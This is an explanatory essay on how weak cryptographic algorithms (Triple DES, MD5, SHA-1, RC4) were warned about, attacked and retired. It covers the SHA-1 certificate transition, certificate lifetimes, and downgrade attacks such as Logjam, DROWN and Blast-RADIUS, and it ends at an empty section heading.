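Triple DES has a different weakness, which comes from its small block size rather than from a flaw in how it mixes the data. It encrypts 64 bits at a time, so a ciphertext block has only 2^64 possible values. As with hash collisions, repeats become likely after about the square root of that number, or 2^32 blocks, which is only 34 gigabytes of data. Cryptographers call this limit the birthday bound.

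A repeat reveals information because of CBC, the usual way of linking blocks in TLS at the time. CBC combines each message block p_i with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

c_i = E(p_i ⊕ c_(i−1)),

where E is the cipher and ⊕ is XOR. If two ciphertext blocks c_i and c_j are equal, the inputs to the cipher must have been equal too, and so

p_i ⊕ p_j = c_(i−1) ⊕ c_(j−1).

An eavesdropper can see everything on the right-hand side of the equation. If one of the two message blocks is part of a web address the eavesdropper already knows, and the other is part of a secret cookie, the eavesdropper can solve the equation for that part of the cookie.

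When NIST sought a successor to DES in 1997, it knew that 64-bit blocks were too short and required candidates to use 128-bit blocks. AES therefore reaches its birthday bound only after about 295 billion gigabytes of data. But software makers kept Triple DES in TLS for compatibility. According to *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, people traditionally dismissed the threat to 64-bit ciphers because an attacker needs to know some of the plaintext and learns only a few secret bits per gigabyte.

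The Sweet32 attack demonstrated the threat in August 2016. Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) used a malicious web page to keep a browser sending requests over one long connection. They expected to need about 785 gigabytes of traffic to recover a cookie, but succeeded after capturing 610 gigabytes in 30.5 hours. That much traffic produces well over a hundred repeated blocks, but most of them link two pieces of text the attacker already knows. The researchers told Pindrop, a security company, that the attack was comparable to the recent attacks on RC4.

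In *About Sweet32*, the cryptographer David Wong (2016) could not imagine the attack being practical in real settings, although he thought faster connections might change that. NIST took it more seriously, and in July 2017 it lowered the limit for three-key Triple DES from 2^32 blocks per set of keys to 2^20, which reduces the chance of a repeated block to about one in 34 million. It later scheduled encryption with Triple DES to end after 2023.

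### How long the warnings lasted

In the table, a practical attack means the first public collision for hash functions and the first public recovery of a cookie within days for ciphers. Each withdrawal date applies to the use named beside it.

| Algorithm | First warning | Theoretical attack | Practical attack | Withdrawal | From warning to practical attack | Withdrawal relative to practical attack |
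|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1993 | 1996, on the compression function | August 2004 | January 2009, main CAs | 11 years | 4 years after |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2005 | February 2017 | January 2017, first browsers | 12 years | 1 month before |
| RC4 | 2001 | 2013 | July 2015 | February 2015, TLS standard | 14 years | 5 months before |
| Triple DES | 1997 | By 1997 | August 2016 | End of 2023, US agencies | 19 years | 7 years after |

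All four warnings were public, and none was enough to end the algorithm's use. The main CAs stopped using MD5 only after someone had forged a certificate, and NIST set an end date for three-key Triple DES only after Sweet32. SHA-1 and RC4 look better in the last column, but experiments had already shown that full attacks on both were close. Two years before the RC4 ban, AlFardan and his colleagues had recovered text encrypted with it. In 2015 researchers found a collision for SHA-1's compression function in ten days on 64 GPUs, and CAs promptly dropped a proposal to issue SHA-1 certificates for longer.

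NIST barred federal agencies from signing with SHA-1 after the end of 2013, earlier than most and more than three years before the first collision. It had set that date in advance, so the ban did not depend on anyone producing a collision.

Waiting was sometimes reasonable. In 1996 nobody could tell whether an MD5 collision was one year away or twenty, and replacing a hash function had an immediate cost. But companies that waited for proof had to switch in a hurry and could miss systems, as Microsoft did.

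### Do algorithms usually fail this slowly?

The intervals of 11 to 19 years are a poor guide to how much warning the next break will give. These four algorithms have long histories because they failed slowly. The table omits SIKE, which was broken in an hour on a laptop, because it had not come into wide use. Including it would add an interval of almost zero. Algorithms also tend to become widely used only after several years of study, which eliminates many of the weakest. Sudden breaks of widely used algorithms are therefore rare in the record, but the record is short and covers few algorithms.

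The bias matters less for the evidence about how people respond. Organisations with more than ten years' notice still tended to wait for an experiment before acting, and faster breaks do not weaken that finding.

Even the algorithms that failed slowly lost some of their strength suddenly. The first published attack on the full MD5 function produced real collisions. Results from 1993 and 1996 had shown that something was wrong, but users could not use them to track a fall in the computation needed for an attack and predict when one would become practical. SHA-1's decline was closer to gradual after 2005, once a single paper had reduced its strength by 11 bits.

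The dates given for practical attacks also cover only attacks that became public. Kaspersky, a security company, found that Flame had been active since at least 2010, and another laboratory found traces that may date from 2007. Flame's victims learned of the forged Microsoft signature only in 2012.

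## How browsers and certificate authorities ended SHA-1 certificates

The web's move away from SHA-1 went better than its move away from MD5. Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 website certificates about a month before the first public collision. Reaching that point took more than three years, largely because websites, certificate authorities and browser makers all had little to gain by changing first.

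### Why nobody wanted to move first

Suppose the bank had replaced its SHA-1 certificate in 2012 with one that used SHA-256, a stronger hash function from the SHA-2 family. Its customers would have been no safer from forgery as long as browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates from any other CA.

The bank would also have shut out customers with old software, since Windows XP could not check SHA-256 signatures without Service Pack 3. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, lost about 145,000 Firefox downloads a week after it moved its own site off SHA-1 in July 2014, according to *CloudFlare and SHA-1 Certificates* (Sullivan, 2014). People with old browsers could no longer reach the page for downloading a new one. Google's home page still used SHA-1 in November 2014.

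CAs had a commercial reason to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates. In *Intent to Deprecate*, the Chrome engineer Sleevi (2014) reported from discussions among CAs that any CA that refused to issue them would have lost customers to its competitors.

A browser maker can protect its own users by rejecting SHA-1, whatever the CAs do. But they then see errors on sites that still work in other browsers, and some users will switch. Chrome did not drop MD5 until December 2011, three years after researchers created their rogue CA. Even then, the change caused problems for companies and schools whose proxy software still relied on MD5.

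### A date from Microsoft and warnings from Chrome

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary body and cannot enforce the proposals it passes. A proposal needs two thirds of the votes from CAs and more than half of those from browser makers, under the rules printed in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 118* (2014). CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (version of 3 December 2026) states that the requirements bind CAs only once software suppliers adopt and enforce them. The suppliers have that power because a CA that the main browsers reject has little to sell to websites.

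In 2011 the Forum recommended that CAs move away from SHA-1 as soon as possible, but it set no date, and CAs were still issuing SHA-1 certificates three years later. Microsoft (2013) set the first firm deadline. On 12 November 2013 it announced that CAs trusted by Windows must stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites and software after 1 January 2016, and that Windows would stop accepting them for websites a year after that.

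Microsoft had reserved the option to change its plan, and Sleevi complained that CAs were not taking the plan seriously. Of the certificates Google saw from 2012 to 2013, 9.6 per cent used SHA-1 and were valid past the start of 2016. The share rose to 14 per cent when Google included 2014. CAs could issue certificates valid for up to 60 months until April 2015 and up to 39 months after that, so a website might buy a SHA-1 certificate just before the deadline and expect to use it until 2019.

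Chrome started showing warnings for SHA-1 certificates years before it blocked them. Google (2014) announced the warnings in September, with the severity depending on when a certificate expired.

| Chrome version | Expires January to May 2016 | Expires June to December 2016 | Expires in 2017 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (November 2014) | No warning | No warning | Padlock with a yellow triangle |
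| 40 (after the holidays) | No warning | Padlock with a yellow triangle | Blank page, as for an unencrypted site |
| 41 (early 2015) | Padlock with a yellow triangle | Padlock with a yellow triangle | Red cross, with "https" struck through |

A website could avoid the warnings by switching to SHA-256 or by getting a SHA-1 certificate that expired before 2016. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, reissued its paying customers' certificates with SHA-1 and set them to expire in late 2015, which kept old browsers working for another year. By the time those certificates expired, CAs would have almost no time left to issue SHA-1 replacements.

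Bruce Morton of Entrust, a CA, objected that the warnings were unnecessary. He argued that ending issuance would stop new collision attacks, and that nobody expected forgers to be able to match the hash of an existing certificate before the last SHA-1 certificates expired in 2019. Sleevi replied that a browser cannot tell when a CA really issued a certificate, because CAs sometimes enter a false start date. Morton's argument also left out forgeries prepared before the deadline. The forger chooses the dates in a false certificate, so the certificate could remain usable for as long as browsers accepted SHA-1.

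Website owners also complained. Some had bought three-year certificates in 2014 and would see them marked in red within months. One company that managed servers for others had more than 40 to update and expected each to take over an hour. Another reader pointed out that Google's own SHA-1 certificates would escape the warnings because Google replaced them every three months.

### Ballot 118 and the fall in SHA-1's share

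On 16 October 2014 the Forum passed Ballot 118, which Microsoft had proposed. Twenty-three CAs and four browser makers voted for it, and one CA, SECOM Trust Systems, voted against. From January 2015 the ballot advised CAs against issuing SHA-1 certificates that would expire after the start of 2017. From 1 January 2016 it banned them from issuing SHA-1 certificates to websites or subordinate CAs. The ballot exempted the CAs' root certificates, because browsers recognise those by identity and do not rely on their signatures.

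The vote gave browser makers little power they didn't already have. Gervase Markham of Mozilla said during the debate that a Forum rule was basically the same as a browser rule, because almost every site has to work in current browsers (Markham (2014), in *Ballot 118*). But because the deadline applied to every CA, none would lose customers to a rival by refusing to issue SHA-1 certificates in 2016.

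No single survey covers the whole transition, so the table below combines several. Sullivan gives the first figure, and Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (2015) identifies the month when SHA-2 overtook SHA-1. The next two figures come from SSL Pulse, a regular survey of popular sites, as reported by CIO's *Mozilla mulls early cutoff for SHA-1 digital certificates* and PKI Consortium (2016). Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) gives the last two.

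| Date | SHA-1's share | What the survey counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Over 80% | Websites that Chrome's changes affected |
| May 2015 | About half | Website certificates |
| October 2015 | 24% | Popular websites |
| December 2015 | 16% | The top 200,000 websites |
| May 2016 | 3.5% | Use of the web by Firefox users |
| October 2016 | 0.8% | Use of the web by Firefox users |

In November 2016 the security company Venafi put the share of websites with SHA-1 certificates at 35 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Final warning*. Most of the popular sites had already switched, so the share of visits that went to sites with SHA-1 certificates could have been much lower.

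Chrome's warnings seem to have changed what CAs sold more than they led owners to replace certificates early. Netcraft found more than 120,000 SHA-1 certificates in use that CAs had issued in 2015, and only 3,900 of them were valid beyond the start of 2017. But roughly 256,000 SHA-1 certificates in total were still due to expire after that date, about as many as in February 2014. The Heartbleed bug, though unrelated to SHA-1, had also helped the move to SHA-256. In April 2014 it exposed the keys of around half a million certificates, and many of the urgent replacements used SHA-256 because CAs had already made it their usual choice.

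### Requests for more time

On 2 October 2015 Symantec, which then ran a large CA, proposed letting CAs issue SHA-1 certificates for another year, provided the certificates expired by the end of 2016. In *Ballot 152*, Andrews (2015) explained that a few very large customers had thousands of certificates to replace and did not allow changes to their systems at the end of the year. He argued that CAs could prevent collisions by putting unpredictable numbers in each certificate. Microsoft, which had set the original deadline, endorsed the proposal.

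Eric Mill warned the Forum's members that large companies could make themselves heard there while the public could not (Mill, in *Ballot 152*). He thought that if the companies lost confidence in the Forum, at worst they would stop using public CAs for internal systems, which he considered an improvement. A new, much lower estimate of the cost of a collision led Andrews to withdraw the proposal on 12 October. Mozilla considered rejecting all SHA-1 certificates from July 2016 but kept to early 2017.

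Mozilla had trouble even with a smaller step. On 1 January 2016, Firefox began to reject SHA-1 certificates with a start date in 2016 or later, which should have affected hardly anyone. But some antivirus programs and company security devices inspect encrypted traffic by replacing each website's certificate with a new one, and some of these signed the new certificates with SHA-1. People behind such devices lost access to every HTTPS site. Firefox could not download a fix because it gets its updates over HTTPS. Mozilla's *Man-in-the-Middle Interfering with Increased Security* (2016) told them to use another browser to download a new version, which accepted the certificates again. Before its next attempt, Mozilla ran an experiment to learn more about these devices (Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1*).

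The strongest case for delay concerned people who could not afford new equipment. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, estimated in December 2015 that 1.69 per cent of browsers, used by over 37 million people, could not handle SHA-2 (Prince, in *SHA-1 Deprecation*). The share was 6.08 per cent in China and 5.39 per cent in Cameroon, but under 1 per cent in the United States. Alex Stamos, Facebook's head of security, estimated the worldwide share at 3 to 7 per cent (The Register, *Facebook wants a kinder, gentler end for SHA-1*, 2015).

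Both companies already had servers that guessed what each browser supported and sent SHA-1 certificates only to the old ones. They asked the Forum to create a "Legacy Verified" certificate so that they could keep doing this after the deadline. The plan would have kept old phones connected, and Prince wanted modern browsers to keep removing support for SHA-1. But until those browsers stopped accepting SHA-1, every new SHA-1 certificate gave forgers another chance to attack their users.

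Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates on schedule. SecurityWeek reported that Facebook stopped using its existing ones in early November 2016 and found "no measurable impact". At least among Facebook's users, either the old phones had largely gone out of use or the earlier estimates had overstated the problem.

### Payment terminals and public exceptions

In February 2016 the payment processor Worldpay told browser makers that it had forgotten to renew some of its SHA-1 certificates before the deadline. It needed nine new ones within days, or more than 10,000 payment terminals around the world would stop working. The terminals could not check SHA-256 signatures and accepted only certificates from certain public CAs.

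Mozilla published the request and its proposed conditions in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance* (Markham, 2016). Symantec could issue the certificates for no more than 90 days at a time. It had to enter them in public logs and announce them to the Forum. Firefox would block them immediately, but this would not affect the terminals, which do not use a browser.

Andrew Ayer objected in the public discussion that other companies would stop taking deadlines seriously. He also noted that publishing a certificate does not protect against a colliding certificate that the attacker keeps hidden. Richard Barnes of Mozilla replied that an attacker would need to influence the certificate's contents before Symantec signed it. Mozilla knew who the applicant was, and Symantec could add unpredictable serial numbers. These points answered the technical objection fairly well, but not the worry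 about precedent.

Mozilla granted the exception and invited other companies in the same position to come forward. Later applicants went through a formal procedure, under a policy that Google had drafted. One was First Data, another payment processor, which said all of its 300,000 affected devices needed SHA-1 certificates (Markham (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*). Mozilla agreed, on condition that the certificates expired by the end of 2016. In its reply, Mozilla conceded that a shorter lifetime might not reduce the risk at the moment of signing, but said a longer one would reward delay and be unfair to companies that had met the deadline (Mozilla's *SHA-1 exception request*, 2016).

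The card industry had a slower timetable. Visa required manufacturers to stop selling terminals without SHA-2 support by 30 April 2017, but shops could keep using terminals they had already bought, and Visa had set no end date for their use (Markham (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*).

### Removal in 2017

Chrome removed support for SHA-1 certificates in version 56, which was scheduled for the end of January 2017 (Whalley, 2016, *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*). Mozilla introduced its block gradually, starting with a small share of Firefox users. *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (Mozilla, 2017) gave 24 February, the day after researchers announced the SHAttered collision, as the date the block was due to reach everyone. Microsoft, which had set the first date, did not block SHA-1 sites in Edge and Internet Explorer until 9 May (Microsoft, 2017).

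The timing was partly luck. Microsoft chose the 2017 cutoff more than three years in advance, and by October 2015, when nearly a quarter of popular sites still used SHA-1, researchers thought a well-funded attacker could already afford to produce a collision. It was also lucky that SHAttered was an ordinary collision, which is hard to use to forge a certificate.

The browser makers changed the incentives of certificate authorities (CAs). Before Chrome's warnings, a CA lost business by refusing to sell SHA-1 certificates. Afterwards, if a CA sold one that lasted until 2018, the customer's website looked broken. Only a few organisations had to respond for this to work, since about a dozen had issued 92 per cent of the SHA-1 certificates that were valid past the start of 2016.

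Many of the remaining SHA-1 certificates then went out of use as they expired. Nobody had to trace every website owner and argue for a change, because each owner eventually needed a new certificate and could no longer get one with SHA-1. Browser makers could also watch SHA-1 use fall and wait to block it until few people would be affected. By then, the warnings had given website owners two years' notice. Firefox's failure in January 2016 came from something Mozilla had not measured.

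### Systems outside the browsers' reach

Companies often run private CAs for their internal networks, and browser makers mostly exempted these from the SHA-1 ban. Chrome let administrators keep accepting SHA-1 from private CAs until 2019. Firefox kept accepting it from any CA that the user had added by hand, and Microsoft also exempted company-run CAs. The exemptions made sense because a company that trusts its own weak certificates mainly endangers itself. They also meant that nobody could tell from the web's falling SHA-1 figures how much SHA-1 remained on internal networks.

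Devices such as payment terminals are harder to migrate when they depend on public CAs, because browser makers can't update them and seldom know they exist until something breaks. Companies had often chosen public CAs for these devices because running their own cost more, and the old devices then became a reason to keep weak certificates available for everyone.

Many programs still lag behind browsers in rejecting unsafe certificates. In October 2026 a researcher showed that anyone could recover the private keys of eight subordinate CAs belonging to the Indian company eMudhra. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates on the day of the report, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. But many other programs do not check for revoked certificates and needed software updates to block these, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

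SHA-1 also survived in less visible parts of the certificate system, such as some messages that report whether a CA has withdrawn a certificate. In January 2026, more than eleven years after Ballot 118, a ballot from CA/Browser Forum (2026) proposed ending all remaining SHA-1 signatures under the Forum's rules for website certificates.

### Certificates that last 47 days

If CAs stop issuing certificates with an algorithm on date D, and a certificate can last at most L, the last certificate using that algorithm expires by D + L. The table shows some of the lifetime limits the web has used or will use, and when the last SHA-1 certificate would have expired under each if CAs had stopped issuing them at the end of 2015.

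| Maximum lifetime | In force from | Last SHA-1 certificate would have expired |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 2011 rules | December 2020 |
| 39 months | April 2015 | March 2019 |
| 398 days | 2020 | February 2017 |
| 200 days | March 2026 | July 2016 |
| 100 days | March 2027 | April 2016 |
| 47 days | March 2029 | February 2016 |

Because certificates could last 39 months, browsers had to block SHA-1 well before the last SHA-1 certificates expired. If the limit had been 47 days, they could have waited seven weeks after CAs stopped issuing them and blocked almost nothing. If renewals are spread evenly, the share of old certificates remaining t days after CAs stop issuing them is 1 − t/L, where L is the certificate lifetime in days. After 30 days, 92 per cent would remain with 398-day certificates and 36 per cent with 47-day ones.

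Apple imposed the 398-day limit alone in 2020, after CAs had refused to accept shorter lifetimes voluntarily (Ristić, *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days*, 2025). It sought the next reduction through the CA/Browser Forum, whose *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed in April 2025 with the support of 25 CAs and all four browser makers that voted. Five CAs abstained and none voted against. One reason the ballot gives is that the web must be able to replace an algorithm quickly, because someone may find a weakness in it at any time. The ballot also argues that browsers enforce expiry dates far more reliably than they learn that a CA has revoked a certificate.

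Shorter lifetimes make manual renewal impractical. The company with 40 servers would have to renew each certificate about eight times a year, which would take more than 300 hours at an hour per renewal. Once software handles renewals, changing the algorithm may only require waiting for the next routine one. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues certificates automatically, will reduce its default lifetime from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027 (Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026)) and to 45 days by 2028 (Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025)).

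Shorter certificate lifetimes are already helping. Hurst (2026) found in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about a quarter of unexpired website certificates come from CAs with a type of elliptic-curve key that Chrome will reject from 15 March 2027, but nearly all of those certificates will expire before then. The CAs themselves still have to switch to other keys by that date. Shorter lifetimes don't help a payment terminal that can check only SHA-1 signatures, because it needs new software before it can accept a certificate that uses any other hash function.

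## Attacks that force systems back to outdated cryptography

Companies that cannot replace old devices, such as payment terminals, often leave an outdated algorithm switched on for them and use a stronger one for everything else. This exposes other users to downgrade attacks, in which someone on the network makes two parties use weaker cryptography than the strongest they both support. A customer with a current browser can then end up using the outdated algorithm that the company kept only for its old devices.

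### How a browser and a server agree on algorithms

In the versions of TLS that websites used in 2015, a connection with a signed key exchange began like this:

1. The browser sends a random number and a list of the combinations of algorithms it supports, called cipher suites.
2. The server picks a suite and replies with its choice and a random number of its own.
3. The server sends its certificate and its half of the key exchange, which it signs.
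4. The browser checks the signature and sends its own half. Both sides now compute the shared key.
5. Each side sends a "Finished" message, a checksum of the whole negotiation that only someone with the shared key can compute.

The first two messages travel unprotected because the two sides have no key yet. An attacker who controls a Wi-Fi router can therefore delete the strong suites from the browser's list. The Finished messages should expose this, because the server received a different list from the one the browser sent, so the two sides' checksums will not match.

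If that check fails, the connection is only as strong as the weakest algorithm that both sides accept. Adding a better algorithm to the server does not help, because the attacker removes it from the list.

### Logjam

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes such an attack, called Logjam. It targets the original form of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which works like X25519 but uses powers of a number instead of an elliptic curve. The server chooses a large prime p and a number g, together called a group. It then picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p, the remainder when g^b is divided by p. The browser picks its own secret a and sends g^a mod p, and both sides derive the shared key from g^(ab) mod p. To find the key, an eavesdropper would have to work out a or b. This is called computing a discrete logarithm, and it gets harder as p gets longer.

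Most websites that offered this exchange used 1024-bit primes. Some also kept an "export" version, limited to 512 bits. Current browsers never asked for the export version, so it seemed harmless to leave it on. The attack works as follows:

1. The browser offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The attacker replaces its list with one that contains only the export version.
2. The server agrees, and signs a message containing a 512-bit prime and g^b mod p.
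3. The attacker changes the server's reply so that it names the ordinary version, and passes on the signed message untouched.
4. The browser finds a valid signature and accepts the 512-bit prime as the server's choice for an ordinary exchange.
5. The attacker computes b and derives the shared key.

The server's signature covered the two random numbers, p, g and g^b mod p, but not the name of the cipher suite, so the browser could not tell that the server had agreed to a different one. Most popular browsers also accepted any prime of at least 512 bits. Cloudflare explained that browser makers had not set a higher minimum because it would have broken some connections, and because people believed that nobody could trick a server into choosing a weak group.

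The attacker has to find b while the browser is waiting. The fastest known method is a version of the number field sieve, and nearly all of its work depends only on the prime p, so it can be done in advance. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on this preparation for each prime, using about ten years of processor-core time. They could then break any key exchange that used the same prime in about 70 seconds on one 36-core machine.

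Two weeks of preparation made it possible to break connections to almost 8 per cent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains, because so many servers used the same few primes. Of those HTTPS sites, 8.4 per cent supported the export version. Among the sites that supported it, 82 per cent used a prime built into the Apache web server, and another 10 per cent used the default prime of an Apache add-on. For all servers with certificates that browsers trust, the paper gives the share supporting the export version as 3.4 per cent in one place and 4.9 per cent in another.

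Shared primes could also endanger connections that an attacker has not downgraded. Adrian and colleagues estimated that the precomputation for one 1024-bit prime would take 45 million core-years, which they thought a government could plausibly carry out. An eavesdropper who had completed it for the most common prime could have read traffic to 18 per cent of popular HTTPS sites.

### Why the Finished messages did not stop it

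The browser and the server received different negotiation messages, so their checksums did not match. But by then the attacker knew the shared key and could compute the Finished message that the browser expected. TLS relied on the negotiated key exchange to protect the negotiation itself, which works only if the attacker cannot break the weakest option in time.

The attacker usually had little time, because most of the browsers that Adrian and colleagues tested timed out after a minute. But Firefox would wait indefinitely if the attacker kept sending it harmless warning messages, and some command-line programs had no time limit. Several browsers also sent their first request before the server's Finished message arrived, to save time. An attacker could record that request, which often contained a password or a login cookie, and decrypt it later.

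### Export ciphers

SSL (the predecessor of TLS) and early TLS included the 512-bit versions because US rules in the 1990s restricted the export of strong cryptography, so software for foreign customers had to use short keys. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, a few months after researchers publicly factored a 512-bit RSA number.

Software makers kept the export versions for compatibility. Apache's shared 512-bit prime dates from 2005, five years after the rules changed. In March 2015, Adrian and colleagues found it on about 564,000 servers with trusted certificates. The rules were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but the leftover export versions exposed Americans as well. Until April 2015, the FBI's website used a 512-bit prime even for ordinary connections, and the researchers decrypted test connections they had made to it.

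### FREAK, POODLE and DROWN

Three other attacks from the same period exploited similar outdated cryptography that servers still supported. The table gives the share of servers that supported the cryptography each attack exploited when researchers announced it. For DROWN, the share also includes servers that were exposed because another server supported it.

| Attack | Leftover | HTTPS sites among the top million | Servers with trusted certificates |
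|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE (October 2014) | SSL 3.0, from 1996 | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| FREAK (March 2015) | 512-bit export RSA | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| Logjam (May 2015) | 512-bit export Diffie-Hellman | 8.4% | 3.4–4.9% |
| DROWN (March 2016) | SSL 2.0, from 1995 | 25% | 22% |

FREAK is similar to Logjam but uses RSA. The attacker asked the server for a 512-bit export key, and a bug in several browsers made them accept the key even though they hadn't requested one. Factoring the key took several hours, but servers typically kept the same key until they restarted, so the attacker could use the result against many connections. FREAK Attack, a site that reported daily scans, later found that the share of trusted servers at risk had dropped to 6.5 per cent, while the share among the top million had fallen only to 8.5 per cent.

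The POODLE attack could downgrade a connection without forging any messages. Some faulty servers failed when a browser offered a recent version of TLS, so browsers responded to a failed connection by trying again with an older version. An attacker could block attempts until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0. The Finished messages still matched because both sides had agreed on SSL 3.0 in that last attempt. The attacker could then exploit a flaw in how SSL 3.0 pads the last block of a message, learning one byte of a login cookie by making the browser repeat a request about 256 times.

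The DROWN attack decrypts TLS connections without the victim's browser ever using the outdated SSL 2.0 protocol. The attacker records ordinary TLS connections in which the browser encrypted a secret with the server's RSA key, then sends altered copies of the ciphertext to a server that has the same key and still accepts SSL 2.0. That server's responses gradually reveal the secret. *DROWN*, the paper on the attack, reports that a typical case requires 1,000 recorded connections and 40,000 probes. Decrypting one of the recorded connections took under eight hours of rented computing and cost $440.

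DROWN Attack, the researchers' site, reported that 33 per cent of all HTTPS servers were exposed. Only about half of these accepted SSL 2.0 themselves. The researchers told Silicon UK, in *A Third Of All HTTPS Servers Are Vulnerable To DROWN OpenSSL Bug*, that the rest shared a key with another server that did, such as the company's mail server. A bank that removed SSL 2.0 from its website could therefore still be exposed through its mail server.

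### MD5 in the RADIUS login protocol

Some systems are never given a stronger algorithm, so an attacker doesn't need to force a downgrade. RADIUS, designed in 1991, lets network equipment check logins with a central server. When an administrator logs in to a switch, the switch sends the name and password to the server with a random number, and the server answers "accept" or "reject". To prove that the answer is genuine, the server adds an MD5 hash. The input to the hash is the answer, the random number and some other fields, followed by a secret that only the server and the switch know.

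*RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful* (Goldberg, Haller and colleagues, 2024) showed how to turn a "reject" into an "accept" with a chosen-prefix collision. The attacker sits between the switch and the server and tries to log in with a wrong password. The two prefixes are the expected rejection and the acceptance the attacker wants. The attacker puts the colliding data for the rejection into a field of the request that the server has to copy into its answer. Both hash inputs end with the same shared secret, which preserves the collision. The genuine rejection and the forged acceptance therefore have the same hash, which the attacker can copy from the first to the second without knowing the secret.

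Every login has a new random number, so the attacker must compute the collision while the switch waits. The researchers needed three to six minutes, longer than the usual time limit of 30 to 60 seconds given on Blast-RADIUS, their site about the attack. But they used processors seven to ten years old, and expected a well-funded attacker to be tens or hundreds of times faster.

MD5 had been unsafe for signatures since 2004, but RADIUS kept it for another two decades, partly because nobody had found a way to exploit it there. Alan DeKok, who leads the most widely used RADIUS server project, wrote in 2023 that the lack of a good attack was "a testament to the design of RADIUS". Goldberg and colleagues replied that it more likely showed how little attention cryptanalysts had paid to the protocol. The type of collision they used had been public since 2007, which supports their view.

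DeKok's IETF draft said that if someone found such an attack, the solution would be to retire RADIUS over UDP, the protocol's usual unencrypted form, entirely. Manufacturers quickly issued patches that add a second check, which the attack cannot forge, but retirement has been slower. The proposed standard, DeKok's *Deprecating Insecure Practices in RADIUS* (2026), was still a draft in July 2026. The IETF's *A Review of RADIUS Security and Privacy* (2026) notes that the unencrypted forms still depend on MD5 for all their security. Nobody can measure how many networks remain exposed, because properly configured RADIUS servers ignore requests from unknown senders.

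### RC4 in Windows networks

Companies that use Windows usually manage their accounts with Active Directory, which checks logins through a protocol called Kerberos. An employee who wants to use a service, such as a database, asks a central server called a domain controller for a ticket. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key made from the password of the service's account.

Any employee can request a ticket for any such service, and so can an intruder who has taken over an employee's computer. In a technique called Kerberoasting, the intruder takes the ticket away and guesses passwords until one decrypts it. This does not depend on the biases in RC4's output. Guessing is faster with RC4 than with AES because Windows makes an RC4 key by hashing the password once, but repeats the hashing thousands of times for an AES key. So the intruder asks for an RC4 ticket, even if the company's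 own computers all use AES.

US Senator Wyden (2025) described the consequences in a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft. In February 2024, a contractor for Ascension, which runs more than 120 hospitals, clicked a malicious link. Attackers used Kerberoasting to take over privileged accounts, then spread ransomware to thousands of computers and stole the data of 5.6 million patients. Wyden blamed Microsoft for leaving RC4 on by default, although AES had long been available. A long password would also have been much harder to guess, but Windows did not require one.

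*Ron Wyden asks FTC to investigate Microsoft for enabling Ascension ransomware attack* reports Microsoft's statement to Fierce Healthcare that RC4 made up less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic but that "disabling its use completely would break many customer systems". The low figure is a reason to expect little disruption from disabling RC4, but it tells us almost nothing about the danger of leaving it enabled. It measures normal use, and an intruder needs only one RC4 ticket from a domain controller that will issue one.

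Microsoft has since changed the default in three steps, set out in *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (Microsoft, 2026):

- From 13 January 2026, domain controllers could log warnings about RC4 requests that would later fail.
- From 14 April, they stopped issuing RC4 tickets for accounts with no encryption setting of their own, but administrators could reverse the change.
- From 14 July, administrators could no longer reverse it.

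RC4 is still part of Windows. WillAftring (2026), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *What is going on with RC4 in Kerberos?* that the company had no plans to remove it. Administrators can still allow it for individual accounts or a whole network. Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) warns that such exceptions remain vulnerable and should be temporary, but sets no date for ending them.

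### Defences against downgrades

In 2015 the IETF published RFC 7507, a defence against the method used in POODLE. A browser that retries with an older version adds a special value to its list of cipher suites. If the server supports a newer version than the browser is offering, it treats the value as a sign that something interfered with the first attempt and refuses the connection. An attacker could delete the value, but the Finished messages would then differ, and the attacker can't break SSL 3.0 fast enough to forge a matching one. The defence does not stop Logjam, which involves no retry.

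TLS 1.3, published in 2018, deals with Logjam by having the server sign the entire negotiation, including the browser's original list and the server's choice. The server signs with its certificate's private key, so an attacker who breaks the key exchange still cannot forge the signature. Adrian and colleagues had pointed out that signing the cipher suite's name would have been enough to stop their attack.

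An attacker might still try to remove TLS 1.3 from the browser's list to make the server fall back to a version with the old, incomplete signature. To prevent this, a server that supports TLS 1.3 but receives a request for an older version ends its random number with a fixed eight-byte marker. The older versions already sign that random number in a Diffie-Hellman exchange, so the attacker cannot remove the marker. If a browser offered TLS 1.3 and finds the marker, it ends the connection, because the marker shows that someone has altered its list. The marker gives less protection when the browser encrypts a secret with the server's RSA key, because the server then signs nothing.

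These defences fail if the attacker can forge the signature. TLS 1.2 still allowed MD5 signatures in 2016, when Bhargavan and Leurent used MD5 collisions to attack the way TLS and similar protocols authenticate their negotiations.

Removing the old algorithm avoids all these difficulties. It is also the only one of these defences that works against DROWN, because nothing is wrong with the victim's own connection. After Logjam, browser makers started rejecting short primes, which protected their users even on servers that kept the export version. In RFC 8996, published in 2021, the IETF told developers to stop using TLS 1.0 and 1.1. Such a ban takes effect only when people change their software and settings. The IETF had prohibited SSL 2.0 in 2011, but five years later 17 per cent of HTTPS servers still accepted it.

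### The case for keeping old algorithms

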